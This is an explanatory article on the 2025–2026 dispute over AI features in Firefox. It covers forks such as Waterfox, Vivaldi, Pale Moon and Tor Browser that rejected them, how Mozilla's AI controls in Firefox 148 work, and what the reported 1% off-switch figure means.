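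The comments are better evidence of what the objectors believed and how strongly. The same few complaints came up on sites with different readers, and many people said they would leave, although threatening to leave is much easier than changing browsers. When someone on Mastodon offered the replies there as proof of public feeling, Archibald answered that the network has a high share of people who dislike AI, so the evidence was "not really useful". He was right about the sample, but another user fairly asked what kind of evidence would be useful, since only Mozilla could measure what all its users do. Even Mozilla's data would have a gap because, as a Slashdot reader had pointed out in December, people who don't want AI in Firefox often block telemetry too.

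## Waterfox, Vivaldi and other browsers that refused AI

Alex Kontos, the developer of the browser Waterfox, replied to Enzor-DeMeo on the day of the announcement. Waterfox is a fork of Firefox, a separate browser built from Firefox's public source code. Kontos started it in 2011, at 16, because he was struggling to find a 64-bit version of Firefox. In _No AI* Here_, Kontos (2025) wrote that he understood the pressure on Mozilla and trusted it to do what it thought best for users, but that its plan was a fundamental mistake. He stood to gain from the dispute, since anyone who left Firefox over AI might move to Waterfox.

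### The browser as the user's agent

Kontos's argument has four steps:

1. A browser is a "user agent", the technical term for a program that represents its user on the web and carries out that person's instructions.
2. An LLM placed between the user and the browser interprets those instructions and decides what the user sees. It becomes another agent, or as Kontos put it, "a user agent user agent".
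3. Nobody can examine how an LLM reaches its decisions, so users can't check whether it is doing what they asked.
4. An off switch doesn't help people who leave the AI on. They would have to keep watch over a system they can't inspect, and Kontos thought the effort would overwhelm them.

He concluded that Waterfox would not include LLMs, "Full stop", but he then limited this to LLMs in their current form and to the foreseeable future.

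Browsers already make many decisions for their users, such as blocking pop-up windows and choosing which old pages to suggest as someone types an address. Waterfox itself uses machine learning to rank those suggestions. So the argument depends mostly on the third step. A programmer can read the rule that blocks a pop-up, but can't read an LLM's reasons for leaving a sentence out of a summary. People can still judge an assistant by its results, as they do with a human one. That works well when the mistakes are visible, but badly for omissions, because a user who never sees a page or paragraph has no reason to look for it. Kontos's worry that an LLM might quietly reshape someone's browsing is most convincing for omissions.

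The fourth step is a better argument against AI that is on by default than against AI in general. If an assistant is off by default, only people who choose to turn it on are exposed to it. Kontos didn't want to stop those people from using AI, and Waterfox lets them install AI extensions.

He also described an AI that reorganises tabs and rewrites the browsing history, but in December 2025 Firefox only suggested tab groups and did not change the history. He was arguing against a product that Mozilla had not yet described. In Youssuff Quips' *Fifteen Years of Waterfox* (2026), an interview published in February, he said this uncertainty was his biggest concern, because Mozilla seemed to be planning "a complete pivot to AI control within the browser". He called the AI browsers Comet and Dia "a recipe for disaster".

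### Translation and large language models

Kontos put an asterisk in his title because Waterfox does contain AI, including Bergamot, the local translation engine that Firefox also uses. He told Youssuff Quips that it also had machine learning for speech and for describing pictures in PDFs. He therefore needed a principle that would allow these tools but exclude LLMs. He wrote in the original post that Bergamot is transparent, does one job on the user's device, and can be audited by inspecting the model. He called LLMs "black boxes" that nobody can audit, and wrote that users can't know what happens to their data.

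Hacker News readers correctly objected that a translation model is a neural network too, and that some of Firefox's LLM features also run on the device. A neural network works by multiplying and adding millions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download Bergamot's numbers, but looking at them doesn't reveal why the model produced one word rather than another. The same is true of any LLM whose maker publishes its numbers. The language model that writes key points for Firefox's link previews runs locally, just as Bergamot does. Bergamot and a small local LLM are therefore about equal in how well people can inspect them and in where they process data.

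The Tor Project had already applied the black-box argument more strictly. It makes Tor Browser, a modified Firefox for anonymous browsing. The project announced in *New Alpha Release* that it had removed various AI features because machine learning systems are "inherently un-auditable" for security and privacy. A contributor quoted in Neowin's *Tor Browser says no to Firefox's AI features as it removes them* accepted that some users might want to risk a "local black box from Mozilla", but the project chose to exclude these features first. To be consistent, anyone who rejects software because neural networks can't be audited should also reject neural translation.

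Kontos corrected his post on 17 December to say that he trusts "constrained, single purpose models with somewhat verifiable outputs" more than general-purpose models with broad access to his browsing, even if both are neural networks. He explained that a person can compare a translation with the original text.

This fixes most of the argument by replacing a claim about how the models work internally with one about how much harm they can do. A bad translation spoils one page, while an assistant that can read every open tab and act for the user can leak private information or follow an attacker's hidden instructions. The claim about verifiable outputs is weaker, since most people who need a translation can't read the original and would have to ask someone who can, or compare two translations.

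But the corrected argument no longer supports a ban on every LLM, only on assistants with broad access, which worried Kontos most anyway. A small local model that summarises one page does one narrow task with little access to the user's browsing, and a reader can check the summary against the page. By Kontos's new standard, it is much closer to Bergamot than to Comet.

Waterfox's formal policy is also less strict than "Full stop". Its *LLM Usage Memorandum* (2026), dated 23 January, rules out LLMs "by default" and lets users turn disabled AI features back on. The remaining difference is that Firefox shows AI features until a user refuses them, while Waterfox keeps LLM features off until a user turns them on. Waterfox's default is close to what many of Mozilla's critics meant by opt-in.

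Even though Bergamot only translates text, people who reject chatbots for being trained on other people's writing without permission have some reason to reject it too. The interviewer told Kontos that Bergamot had been trained on copyrighted text collected from the web, which Kontos hadn't known. He said that the practice arguably didn't respect "the spirit of creator consent", though it seemed to be legal in many countries, and that he would need to do more research.

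### Vivaldi and Pale Moon

The Norwegian company Vivaldi builds its browser on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, so it doesn't depend on Mozilla. It had refused to add LLM features well before December 2025. In a 2024 post, Vivaldi gave three main reasons:

- **Copying:** LLMs sometimes repeat their training text word for word, including copyrighted or private material.
- **Accuracy:** The people who rate a model's answers during training can't check them all, so the training rewards text that sounds confident, whether or not it is true.
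- **Energy:** LLMs use vast amounts of power and computer hardware.

Slashdot's *Vivaldi Browser Doubles Down On Gen AI Ban* attributes these concerns to Vivaldi developer Julien Picalausa. Because of them, the company ruled out a chatbot, a summariser and an engine that suggests text for forms "until more rigorous ways to do those things are available".

In August 2025 Vivaldi repeated that promise, and its chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, wrote that AI assistants would turn "the joy of exploring into inactive spectatorship". The company cited research by Pew, an American polling organisation, which found that people clicked ordinary search results about half as often when an AI summary appeared above them. The sites that published the summarised material therefore get fewer visitors.

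Kontos objected to what an LLM might do to its user without their knowledge. Vivaldi was concerned about false or copied text and about websites losing visits, which would remain problems even if users could inspect every step. The accuracy argument has weakened because models have improved a great deal since early 2024. The argument about visits may grow stronger as models improve, because a better summary gives the reader less reason to open the page. But Pew studied search results rather than browser features, so its finding applies more closely to Firefox's link previews than to a tool that summarises a page someone has already opened.

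Vivaldi also left more room than Kontos did to add AI later. It said it would use AI that helps people explore without stealing intellectual property or compromising privacy or the open web. Meanwhile, users can open any chatbot as an ordinary website.

Pale Moon, a small community browser, has a broader ban than Waterfox, covering AI in general rather than just LLMs, and gives less argument for it. On its home page, Pale Moon promises "no DRM or A.I. integration" and also rules out advertisements and telemetry. The two projects disagree about DRM (digital rights management), the software that restricts copying of films and music. Kontos was proud that Waterfox had obtained Widevine, Google's DRM system, so that its users could watch protected streaming services.

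When Mozilla announced its AI off switch, Pale Moon's founder, who uses the name Moonchild, complained on the Pale Moon forum that Mozilla had added unpopular AI without asking and then boasted about letting people block it (*Firefox going AI, to the surprise of nobody*).

But Pale Moon's ban doesn't cover how its developers write the browser. In the Pale Moon forum thread *Pale Moon's PR Problem* (2026), a developer wrote in May that contributors could submit code written with AI help if they checked and understood it. A few days later, athenian200 proposed nine rules for such code in *Tentative LLM contribution guidelines*. Contributors would have to test the code, submit it in small pieces, name the model they used and take responsibility for later faults. Moonchild called the proposal a "great write-up".

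### What a fork can remove

Firefox's licence lets anyone copy and change its code, so a fork's developers can remove any AI feature. The simplest way is to turn the feature off by default. A GamingOnLinux reader found that LibreWolf, another Firefox fork, comes with browser.ml.enable set to "false". The code for running local models is still there, but it stays idle. Tor's developers went further and removed whole components, including the chatbot sidebar and link previews.

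Waterfox seems to remove some AI code and turn other AI features off by default. A user on Pale Moon's forum believed that Waterfox simply left out the LLM code, but Waterfox's memorandum says users can turn some AI features back on, so at least part of that code must remain.

Removing AI is a recurring job because Mozilla keeps adding AI features. In a statement that a user posted on the discussion network Lemmy (2025), LibreWolf's developers said they had never supported generative AI and never would. They admitted that a Perplexity search option and link previews had "slipped through", and promised to remove or disable such features once they learned of them. LibreWolf users may still see a new AI feature until somebody reports it.

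Tor Browser and Waterfox reduce this work by using Firefox's Extended Support Release, which gets new features about once a year and security fixes in between. The yearly update is still a large task. When Tor's developers moved to the 2025 edition, they reviewed roughly 200 Firefox bug reports for possible effects on privacy and anonymity, according to CyberInsider's *Tor Browser 15.0 arrives with usability and productivity upgrades*.

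A Firefox fork can't easily do without Mozilla's engine, Gecko. Kontos told Youssuff Quips that Mozilla had not designed Gecko to work apart from Firefox, which makes it hard to use separately and hard to maintain. He works on Waterfox by himself, with occasional contributors, and would consider moving it to WebKit, Apple's engine. If the loss of Google's payments forced Mozilla to stop developing Gecko, Waterfox would have to switch to WebKit or find someone else to maintain Gecko.

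People who switch from Firefox to Waterfox therefore still rely on Mozilla's engineers, but their searches no longer help to pay those engineers. Waterfox also has money problems. Kontos said that Waterfox's income was good until Microsoft ended its Bing search partnerships, and that other search companies then negotiated more aggressively. He has started a paid search service, hoping to become independent of them.

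Pale Moon develops its own engine, Goanna, from an old Firefox code base, so it doesn't automatically receive Mozilla's new AI features. The drawback is that some websites don't work properly and may require another browser, according to Pale Moon's home page. Its developers used to move to a newer version of Firefox from time to time, remove what they disliked and restore what Mozilla had dropped. The Pale Moon forum's *Porting code from later Mozilla releases* (2026) explains that they stopped because later versions relied too heavily on the programming language Rust and had lost too much of XUL, the older technology behind Pale Moon's add-ons.

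Even Pale Moon still needs Mozilla's security work. In April 2026, sinfulosd asked in *This might spawn THOUSANDS of vulnerabilities on Pale Moon (Or might not)* whether new AI models would expose the browser to attack. Moonchild replied that the project had always examined every security problem reported by Mozilla and fixed those that applied. AI-assisted reports to Mozilla had increased, but Moonchild had seen no increase in problems affecting Pale Moon. Most of the reports concerned messages between Firefox's separate processes, but Pale Moon runs as a single process.

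By 1 June, security reports from Mozilla had changed the workload at Pale Moon. In the forum thread *Stepping back from new code tasks* (2026), a developer called the flood of reports "insanity". A contributor replied that Pale Moon couldn't realistically ban AI-generated code. Mozilla was almost certainly using AI, the contributor argued, so any code taken from it might be partly AI-written, and a ban would also deprive a small project of useful contributions.

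### Kontos against "no AI at all"

Waterfox users had the same argument in September 2026. Kontos had just criticised the privacy policy of Mozilla's partnership with the French AI company Mistral, and added that LLMs are useful tools. Some users were angry. They wanted software with no AI at all, and asked him to drop what they called "AI commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code). He could only guess that they meant changes coming from Mozilla.

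Kontos (2026) answered on 18 September in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*. He wrote that his refusal to put LLMs in the browser would probably never change. He now gave privacy as the main reason, arguing that even a local LLM could be a risk. But he defended using LLMs to find security flaws, and said that rejecting the resulting fixes was "cutting off your nose to spite your face".

His main example was Firefox, where he said LLMs had found more than 423 security bugs and over 100 volunteers had fixed them. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 423 was the total number of security bugs it fixed in April 2026, including those found without AI. In a typical month of 2025, it fixed 20 to 30. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found 271 of the 423. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other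 111 itself, about two thirds of them with AI. AI therefore found roughly 345 of the bugs, or four in five, not counting any that outsiders found with it. Mozilla also says that more than 100 "people" contributed code, but doesn't call them volunteers.

The corrected figures still support Kontos's argument. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as highly severe, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Some of the flaws AI found were 15 or 20 years old, so forks could have inherited them. Mozilla has also published details of several flaws, which an attacker could use against a browser without the fixes.

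This position is consistent with the correction Kontos made in December. Mozilla's system prompts a model to look for a bug in a particular piece of code and build a test that demonstrates it. The task is narrow, people can check the result by running the test, and the model doesn't need access to anyone's browsing. Kontos had said in February that he uses AI himself, mostly to search code and save typing. He found it useless for anything new, and asked contributors to disclose AI-written code so he would know what to check more closely.

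He was less fair to some of his opponents. He listed everyday technologies that use machine learning, including spam filters, autocorrect and satellite navigation, and asked whether people who call themselves "anti-AI" use any technology at all. He also called a blanket rejection of AI "ableist", because translation and image descriptions help disabled people. This is a good answer to anyone who literally wants no AI, but a person can use a spam filter and still refuse to support the companies that build LLMs. In a Mastodon message reproduced on Elektrine, one user asked Waterfox for its stance on the financial bubble, exploited labour and climate damage that the user associated with generative AI. Kontos wrote in September that he didn't support the environmental destruction and considered much AI art and music to be theft, but these concerns didn't change his view of AI in security work.

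People who asked for "no AI" could mean at least five things, and a browser maker would have to do something different to satisfy each:

| What "no AI" meant | Who took this view | What a browser maker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant with broad access to browsing | Kontos, in his correction | Leave the assistant out or keep it off |
| No generative AI features | LibreWolf's developers | Find and remove each new feature |
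| No AI of any kind among the browser's features | Pale Moon | Give up local translation too |
| No AI in the making of the browser | Some Waterfox users | Reject many of Mozilla's security fixes |
| No support for the AI industry | Some critics of generative AI as a whole | Avoid every engine whose developers use or fund AI |

In December 2025 all of these people could oppose Mozilla's plan together, and Waterfox's headline appealed to all of them. The German technology site heise online ran the headline *Waterfox positions itself as an AI-free Firefox alternative*, though the article explained the distinction between translation and LLMs. Kontos told Youssuff Quips that "AI-free" wasn't his exact stance. But he had put "No AI" in his own title and marked the exception only with an asterisk, so he was partly responsible for the misunderstanding he complained about in September.

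## The AI controls in Firefox 148

Mozilla gave users settings to choose which AI features to leave out, whereas the developers of rival browsers made that choice for their users. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, announced the settings on 2 February in Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026). Varma wrote that many people wanted nothing to do with AI while others wanted useful AI tools, and that Mozilla would keep building AI features for people who want them. The settings appeared the same day in Nightly, Firefox's daily test version, and reached the beta version two days later. Firefox 148 brought them to the standard desktop browser on 24 February.

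### How the controls work

The new settings page, AI controls, covers the five features Firefox already had: page translation, image descriptions in PDFs, tab grouping, key points in link previews, and the chatbot sidebar. Each has a drop-down menu. The support page, Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, defines three settings:

- **Available:** The user can see the feature and use it.
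- **Enabled:** The user has opted in to the feature.
- **Blocked:** The user can't see or use the feature, and Firefox deletes any local model it has downloaded for it.

Some early testers of the page couldn't tell Available from Enabled. In the Mozilla forum thread *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, Firefox product manager stef explained that an Available feature is visible but inactive. The user has to agree before using it, and Firefox downloads the local model only on first use. One tester, Tony2077, still thought the distinction was unnecessary, and another, Alarm-Siren, wanted the settings page to explain it.

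The Block AI enhancements toggle sits above the menus and is off by default. When a user turns it on and confirms the choice, Firefox sets all five features to Blocked and removes their buttons, their menu entries and the pop-ups that advertise them. It deletes the downloaded models and, according to stef, forgets any earlier consent. While the toggle is on, Firefox also blocks generative AI features that Mozilla adds later. Mozilla promised that updates would not change these settings.

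Mozilla doesn't offer every AI feature in every language or region, and the AI controls page hides the ones that aren't available to a user. In sopsal's *Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*, a ticket in Mozilla's bug tracker, a tester reported that the page left out link previews, PDF descriptions and tab grouping in a few non-English editions of Firefox.

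### Blocking everything except translation

Suppose someone uses Firefox to translate French news sites and wants no other AI features. They open the settings, choose AI Controls, turn on Block AI enhancements and confirm. This blocks all five features and deletes the French translation model from the device. They then set the Translations menu back to Available. The next time they open a French page, Firefox can offer to translate it, and it downloads the model again if they accept. The other four features stay hidden. If Mozilla later adds another AI feature, Firefox blocks that too, because the toggle is still on.

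The toggle therefore sets a general rule, and users can make exceptions to it. Some testers expected something simpler. The forum user samuelitooooo thought that turning the toggle on should grey out the individual menus, and another person wanted "no loopholes". stef replied that Mozilla had kept the menus active for people who want AI blocked in general but find translation useful.

This exception was a late addition. In *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly*, the person writing for Mozilla's developer account recalled noticing that the planned switch did not let users keep one feature while blocking all other present and future ones, and pushing for that option. Mozilla had also polled people on Mastodon about how the switch should treat translation, and 49% of voters wanted to be able to turn translation back on while other AI stayed off.

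### What the controls leave out

According to Mozilla's support page, the AI controls don't cover "traditional machine learning", meaning systems that classify, rank or personalise, which Firefox has used for many years. Users therefore can't turn off all machine learning with the switch. The boundary isn't purely technical, because Mozilla counts suggesting which open tabs belong together as generative AI, even though it is a kind of classification. Mozilla also counts translation as generative AI, so the switch covers both.

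Blocking AI affects extensions that use the AI Firefox provides, but an extension can still send text to an outside AI service. The controls don't affect websites or search engines either. A forum user, AmsRed, had blocked AI "every which way possible" and was still getting AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results. Others replied in stef's thread that Firefox can't control what Google sends. They suggested hiding the answers with a filter list for uBlock Origin or avoiding them with a special search address.

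One person replied that a browser should offer this protection without such workarounds. uBlock Origin shows that browser software can hide Google's answers, so Mozilla could try to build something similar. Mozilla would have to keep up with changes to Google's pages, which it had never promised to do, as Archibald's promise concerned AI features in Firefox.

In *Thin Line*, an article for Linux Magazine, Quabeck (2026) checked whether the toggle works for the features it does cover, using Wireshark (a program that records network traffic), decryption and a series of controlled tests. This method can reveal whether Firefox still contacts an AI service or downloads a model after the user has blocked AI. It's less useful for detecting a model already on the device, which can run without a connection. To rule that out, a tester would also have to monitor processor activity and look for leftover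 model files.

Simpler checks favoured Mozilla. Quips (2026), the blogger who had interviewed Kontos, tried the toggle as soon as it reached Nightly and found that it worked "pretty much like you might expect". That carries some weight because the rest of the post, *Firefox's AI Kill Switch is a Trap*, attacks the switch. The privacy site Techlore also concluded that the switch works and isn't hard to find.

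### Phones, companies and the extended-support release

Firefox 148 brought the AI controls only to computers. Mozilla later turned them on for Android in the Nightly version of Firefox 151, as matt-tighe recorded in *Move AI Controls into Nightly*. By September both Android and iPhone users had them, according to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2026). On Android they cover translation, voice search and Shake to Summarize, which summarises a page when the user shakes the phone. On iPhones they cover translation and page summaries. Recent iPhones can produce the summaries with Apple's AI, but older ones use a model on Mozilla's servers. Blocking summaries on an older iPhone therefore also stops Firefox from sending page text to Mozilla to be summarised.

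The Extended Support Release was still based on Firefox 140 in February, so its users had to wait for the next yearly edition, version 153, to get the AI controls.

Companies and schools could turn off some of Firefox's AI before ordinary users could. Their administrators can manage Firefox through policies, which are settings applied to many computers at once. In Firefox 144, released in October 2025, Mozilla introduced a policy called GenerativeAI that could disable the chatbot, link previews and tab grouping. Windows Report's *Firefox now lets you disable AI* presented the policy as a response to complaints from administrators and users, and pointed out that ordinary users had got nothing similar.

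That policy didn't match the new controls, because it left out translation, which had its own policy, and image descriptions in PDFs. The developer responsible explained in Mozilla's *Policy templates for Firefox 148 and Firefox ESR 140.8* that this was deliberate, because a wider policy would have turned off existing features that some organisations might want. Many organisations evidently preferred a complete policy. When a replacement wasn't included in Firefox 149, mkaply reported "pushback from enterprise folks" in *Introduce a new policy that maps directly to the AI controls*, and Mozilla added it in a small update, 149.0.2.

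Mozilla's new *AIControls* policy lets an administrator block AI by default and lock the setting so that employees can't change it. Mozilla's example blocks every AI feature except translation. eWeek found no documented equivalent for phones.

### The December promises and the meaning of opt-in

Enzor-DeMeo, quoted in TechRadar, had promised a "clear way" to turn AI off and had given a date for it. Archibald had added three promises about what the switch would do and how the features would behave.

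| Promise in December | What Mozilla released | Did Mozilla keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear way to turn AI off | One toggle on its own settings page, followed by a confirmation screen | Yes |
| Release in the first quarter of 2026 | Firefox 148 on 24 February, five weeks before the deadline | Yes for the standard desktop browser, but later for phones and the Extended Support Release |
| An option to disable all AI features completely | A block on Mozilla's generative AI features, with older machine learning left running | Mostly |
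| Removed features never reappear | Settings that last through updates, and a block on later features | Yes, by Mozilla's account |
| All AI features are opt-in | Features that stay inactive until the user agrees, but whose buttons and offers appear first | Yes in Archibald's sense |

Because the toggle is off by default, Firefox shows its AI features to anyone who hasn't blocked them. The features are still opt-in by Archibald's definition, which requires only that nothing runs until the user acts. stef wrote that nothing runs or downloads while a feature is only Available. Image descriptions are the least clear case because, according to Mozilla's support page, Firefox suggests them "automatically" when someone adds a picture to a PDF. They meet Archibald's definition only if Firefox asks the user to agree before the first description, as stef's explanation implies.

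The test is easy to pass because one click can count as agreement. A forum user, Herbburgleman, highlighted some text, accidentally chose the wrong menu item and was "disgusted" to have started an AI tool without meaning to opt in to anything. Another forum user thought Available was about as bad as Enabled, because Firefox kept offering AI whenever someone grouped tabs. The developer account confirmed that even after a user cancelled the AI suggestion, the button would reappear the next time they made a group unless they blocked the feature in the settings.

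Mozilla has since applied a stricter standard to at least one feature. Custom widgets, small tools that AI generates on request, require users to opt in through Firefox Labs, the settings section for experiments. Mozilla could have introduced the chatbot and link previews to everyone this way, though fewer people would have found them.

### Approval, and calls for a different default

Much of the praise came from people who dislike AI. In *Appreciating the nuance in configuration*, posted on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, josh (2026) was "not at all a fan" of the added AI but liked being able to block it by default and keep one feature. On Mozilla's forum, myspace said they had quickly turned off everything except translation, and acburt wrote that the controls had made Firefox their preferred browser. Alarm-Siren had no interest in AI and was glad to stop hunting through about:config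 after each update.

Other users wanted more AI. RJCA, who reads and takes notes on a lot of material online, complained that Firefox couldn't summarise a PDF or answer questions about a page without copying and pasting. This was the only reason RJCA didn't use Firefox as the default browser. The best argument for a switch is that it lets Mozilla serve both RJCA and Alarm-Siren with the same program.

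The most common request was to make blocking the default. PurpleRaccoon wanted Firefox to start with AI blocked and to show the confirmation screen when someone unblocks it. The screen would explain how unblocking AI affects their privacy. Mozilla instead asks for confirmation when someone blocks AI. Signez called this a "scare screen" and compared it to the tricks large technology companies use to make people think twice.

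PurpleRaccoon's arrangement makes more sense. A user who blocks AI by mistake can reverse it in a minute and download the models again, but nobody can take back text they have sent to a chatbot company. If Firefox shows only one warning, it should come before the step that is harder to undo.

The developer account defended Mozilla's choice of default by guessing that people would dismiss AI as a whole and miss out on translation. stef replied to samuelitooooo's point about greying out the menus, but not to their suggestion that AI should be off by default. Alarm-Siren proposed that Firefox ask new users for their preference at first launch, much like the compromise a Hacker News reader had suggested in December. That would address Mozilla's worry about translation if the question listed translation separately.

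People also disagreed about the word "block". Alarm-Siren thought it made AI sound malicious, or made the user sound obstructive, and preferred "disabled". The developer account explained in the Mastodon thread that Mozilla chose "block" because a disabled button usually stays on the screen in grey, whereas a blocked feature disappears.

### Responsibility and harm to others

Quips objected that a working switch let Mozilla turn December's question, whether Firefox should become an AI browser at all, into a question about settings. Anyone who leaves AI on then appears to have chosen it, which hides Mozilla's own decision to build it. Quips called the switch an "accountability sink", an arrangement that obscures the consequences of a decision so that nobody has to answer for it.

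Users can't override some of Mozilla's decisions in their settings. Mozilla chose the five chatbots that the sidebar offers: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. Quips pointed out that none of them is open source. Mozilla also used Google's Gemini to translate articles on its support site, overwriting the work of volunteers, and people who block every AI feature in Firefox still see those translations. The leader of the Japanese volunteer group left after contributing to more than 1,000 articles over 20 years, and the group disbanded.

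The argument is weaker as an account of Mozilla's motives. Quips dated the change of subject to the Mastodon post of 18 December, but Enzor-DeMeo had already promised in a post two days earlier that people could turn AI off. People can also still hold Mozilla responsible when there is a switch, as Quips did. Quips also wrote that Mozilla was putting $1.4 billion into AI, but that figure matches its entire reserves and is far larger than its AI budget for 2026.

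Mozilla did respond to one of Quips's complaints. In a Mastodon poll on how the switch should treat translation, its staff had described the translation models as trained on open data. Quips checked Mozilla's documentation and found that the models' main source was OPUS, a collection of translated texts, most of which don't have permissive licences. Others raised the same point, and Mozilla apologised but said it didn't think the error had affected the poll. Quips called the original statement a lie. The evidence shows that it was wrong, but not that the staff who wrote it knew this. Mozilla also had no good way to know whether the error had affected the poll, since some people may have voted to keep translation because they believed its training data was open.

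The finished switch also doesn't address Hidde's objection from December, because a user who turns AI off doesn't protect anyone from the effects of other people's use. If Hidde is right about those effects, their size depends on how many people use the features, so the default, which Mozilla left unchanged, matters more than the switch.

The controls meet some of Hidde's other requests. Firefox is not supposed to undo a user's refusal of AI features, and four of the five original features still run on the device. Hidde had also asked Mozilla to be honest with users about the risks. As a step toward that, Alarm-Siren suggested marking on the settings page which features work locally and which send data to a server.

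The switch may also help people who have left Firefox. Hidde, who already used a fork without AI, expected the switch to make the fork easier to keep up to date. The Tor Project's *Review Mozilla 2005800* records a hope that the new settings could help Tor Browser's developers hide AI options.

### Whether the backlash caused the switch

Varma credited both Mozilla's community and its "ongoing commitment to offer choice". Under Herbburgleman's request for an off switch, a commenter named AliceWyman linked to ticket 2005800 in Mozilla's bug tracker, "Add Disable AI section to gen ai settings", and dated it to 12 December 2025, four days before Enzor-DeMeo's post. The Tor Project's review describes the ticket as adding settings whose names begin with "browser.ai.control", and the released AI controls use settings with those names. Work on the switch had therefore started before the announcement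 that caused the backlash.

Users had been objecting for much longer. In September 2024, when the chatbot was still an experiment and off by default, andi.m.mcclure asked Mozilla for an edition without it in *Offer downloads of Firefox with "AI Chatbot" feature removed*. The company policy followed in October 2025. In November, AI Window drew hostile replies, and Dash advised Mozilla to add an off button. At about the time of the December ticket, julienw reported in *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot* that users who didn't want AI expected one global switch. These users were changing hidden settings themselves, but the setting that looked like a global switch didn't remove the chatbot.

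The ticket of 12 December doesn't prove that Mozilla would have released the switch in February, because many tickets are never acted on. julienw's ticket still had nobody assigned to it three months later. After 16 December, however, Mozilla had a public deadline from its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, who later said that the company had expedited the feature. The release shows some signs of hurry. The developer account had asked for a list of downloaded models, but there wasn't time to include it in Firefox 148. A "settings" link in the tab-grouping offer led to the general settings instead of the new page, and the company policy didn't cover everything.

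User opposition was probably the main cause of the switch, but much of it came before Enzor-DeMeo's announcement. Mozilla may also have planned the switch to accompany his promise that AI would be a choice, which would explain why the ticket came only four days earlier. The December backlash most likely affected when the switch arrived and how firmly Mozilla committed to it. Mozilla would probably have released some kind of off switch anyway, though perhaps later.

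## How many users turned AI off

About 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely in the months after Mozilla released the AI controls, and 3% turned off specific features. Enzor-DeMeo gave these figures on 25 August 2026, in the essay in which he admitted he had "missed the message" in December. "Almost nobody used it," he wrote of the switch. He called the backlash a "gut punch" and said he deserved it. Because the AI features were optional and he had said so, he had not expected the word AI to cause trouble.

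He wrote that Mozilla sped up work on the switch after the announcement, partly because of the backlash and partly because he too was annoyed at seeing AI everywhere. In the essay, he presents building the switch as one of his first decisions as chief executive. In June he had told the technology site CNET that it "was honestly on the roadmap" and that he brought it forward after hearing from users, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. The June account fits better with the ticket in Mozilla's bug tracker, which predates his announcement by four days.

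He said most people found features such as translation valuable and were more likely to turn off those that felt closer to generative AI. He suspects that people are divided partly because these features create something. He gave no figures for individual features, so readers can't check how large the difference was. Translation also runs on the user's device and solves an obvious problem, which may matter more to people than how much the software creates.

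Enzor-DeMeo warned that it would be "another mistake" to conclude from the low figures that people love AI. "They don't," he wrote.

### What the percentages count

Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, a figure two Mozilla engineers repeated in July (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026, *A Browser's Perspective*). The 1% who turned AI off completely would be about 2 million people, and the 3% who turned off some features would be about 6 million. The essay doesn't say whether the two groups overlap. If the 3% includes the 1%, about 6 million people turned something off. If the groups are separate, the total is about 8 million. The Next Web wrote that "another 3%" had turned off some features, which suggests the total is 8 million, or 4% of users.

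The period these percentages cover is also unclear. Enzor-DeMeo had already given CNET the same percentages by mid-June, less than four months after the switch came out. Either they hadn't changed by late August or he was repeating old numbers.

He also didn't say which users the 1% is a share of. PiunikaWeb (2026), citing the CNET interview, reported that it covers both phones and computers. Phones got the AI controls later than computers, so some of those users may not have had them. This probably makes little difference. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), a company's analysis of Cloudflare data, found that about nine in ten Firefox sessions take place on a computer. Even if a third of all users didn't have the controls, the share among the rest would be only 1.5%.

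The word "completely" may matter more. Someone who blocks everything except translation hasn't turned AI off completely, so they may be in the 3% rather than the 1%. Nearly half the voters in Mozilla's Mastodon poll had wanted that option. The 1% could therefore leave out many people who object to generative AI.

Enzor-DeMeo did not explain how Mozilla measured this. Telemetry is the likely source. Firefox counts its users through a daily usage ping, a small message that is separate from its other data collection and has its own opt-out, according to Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox*. Mozilla can therefore count someone among the 200 million without receiving any information about their AI settings.

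Mozilla's data probably understates the share of users who have blocked AI, because people who refuse telemetry are likely to refuse AI more often than average. As an invented example, suppose that one user in ten sends no data about settings, and that 20% of those people have blocked AI, compared with 1% of everyone else. The true share would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the 1% Mozilla would see. The real numbers may be far lower.

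### Whether the objectors were few

The Next Web concluded that most people who had asked for a kill switch either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping. That doesn't follow from the figures, which are shares of all users, not of the people who asked. Everyone who complained in December could have used the switch without bringing the total above 1%, or two million people, which is more than 5,000 times the number of comments in the main December threads and articles.

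The figures would not include objectors who moved to Waterfox or another browser. Others had already changed the hidden settings in about:config, so they had less reason to open the new page, and Enzor-DeMeo didn't say whether Mozilla counts them.

Inertia also keeps the figures low. In Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era*, Varma used it to explain why people stay with larger companies' browsers: "There’s just never a reason to question the default." Firefox users have already rejected one default by installing the browser, but most still leave its settings alone. The habit that Varma blames for Firefox's small market share therefore also helps keep its AI defaults in place.

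Other figures for Firefox give some idea of what counts as a high or low number:

| What users did | Share of users | Approximate number | How long they had to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned AI off completely | 1% | 2 million | Less than four months |
| Turned off specific AI features | 3% | 6 million | Less than four months |
| Tried the chatbot sidebar | 5% | 10 million | Since 2024 |
| Installed uBlock Origin | 5% | 10 million | Many years |
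| Actively used the built-in VPN | 0.4% | 800,000 | About three months |

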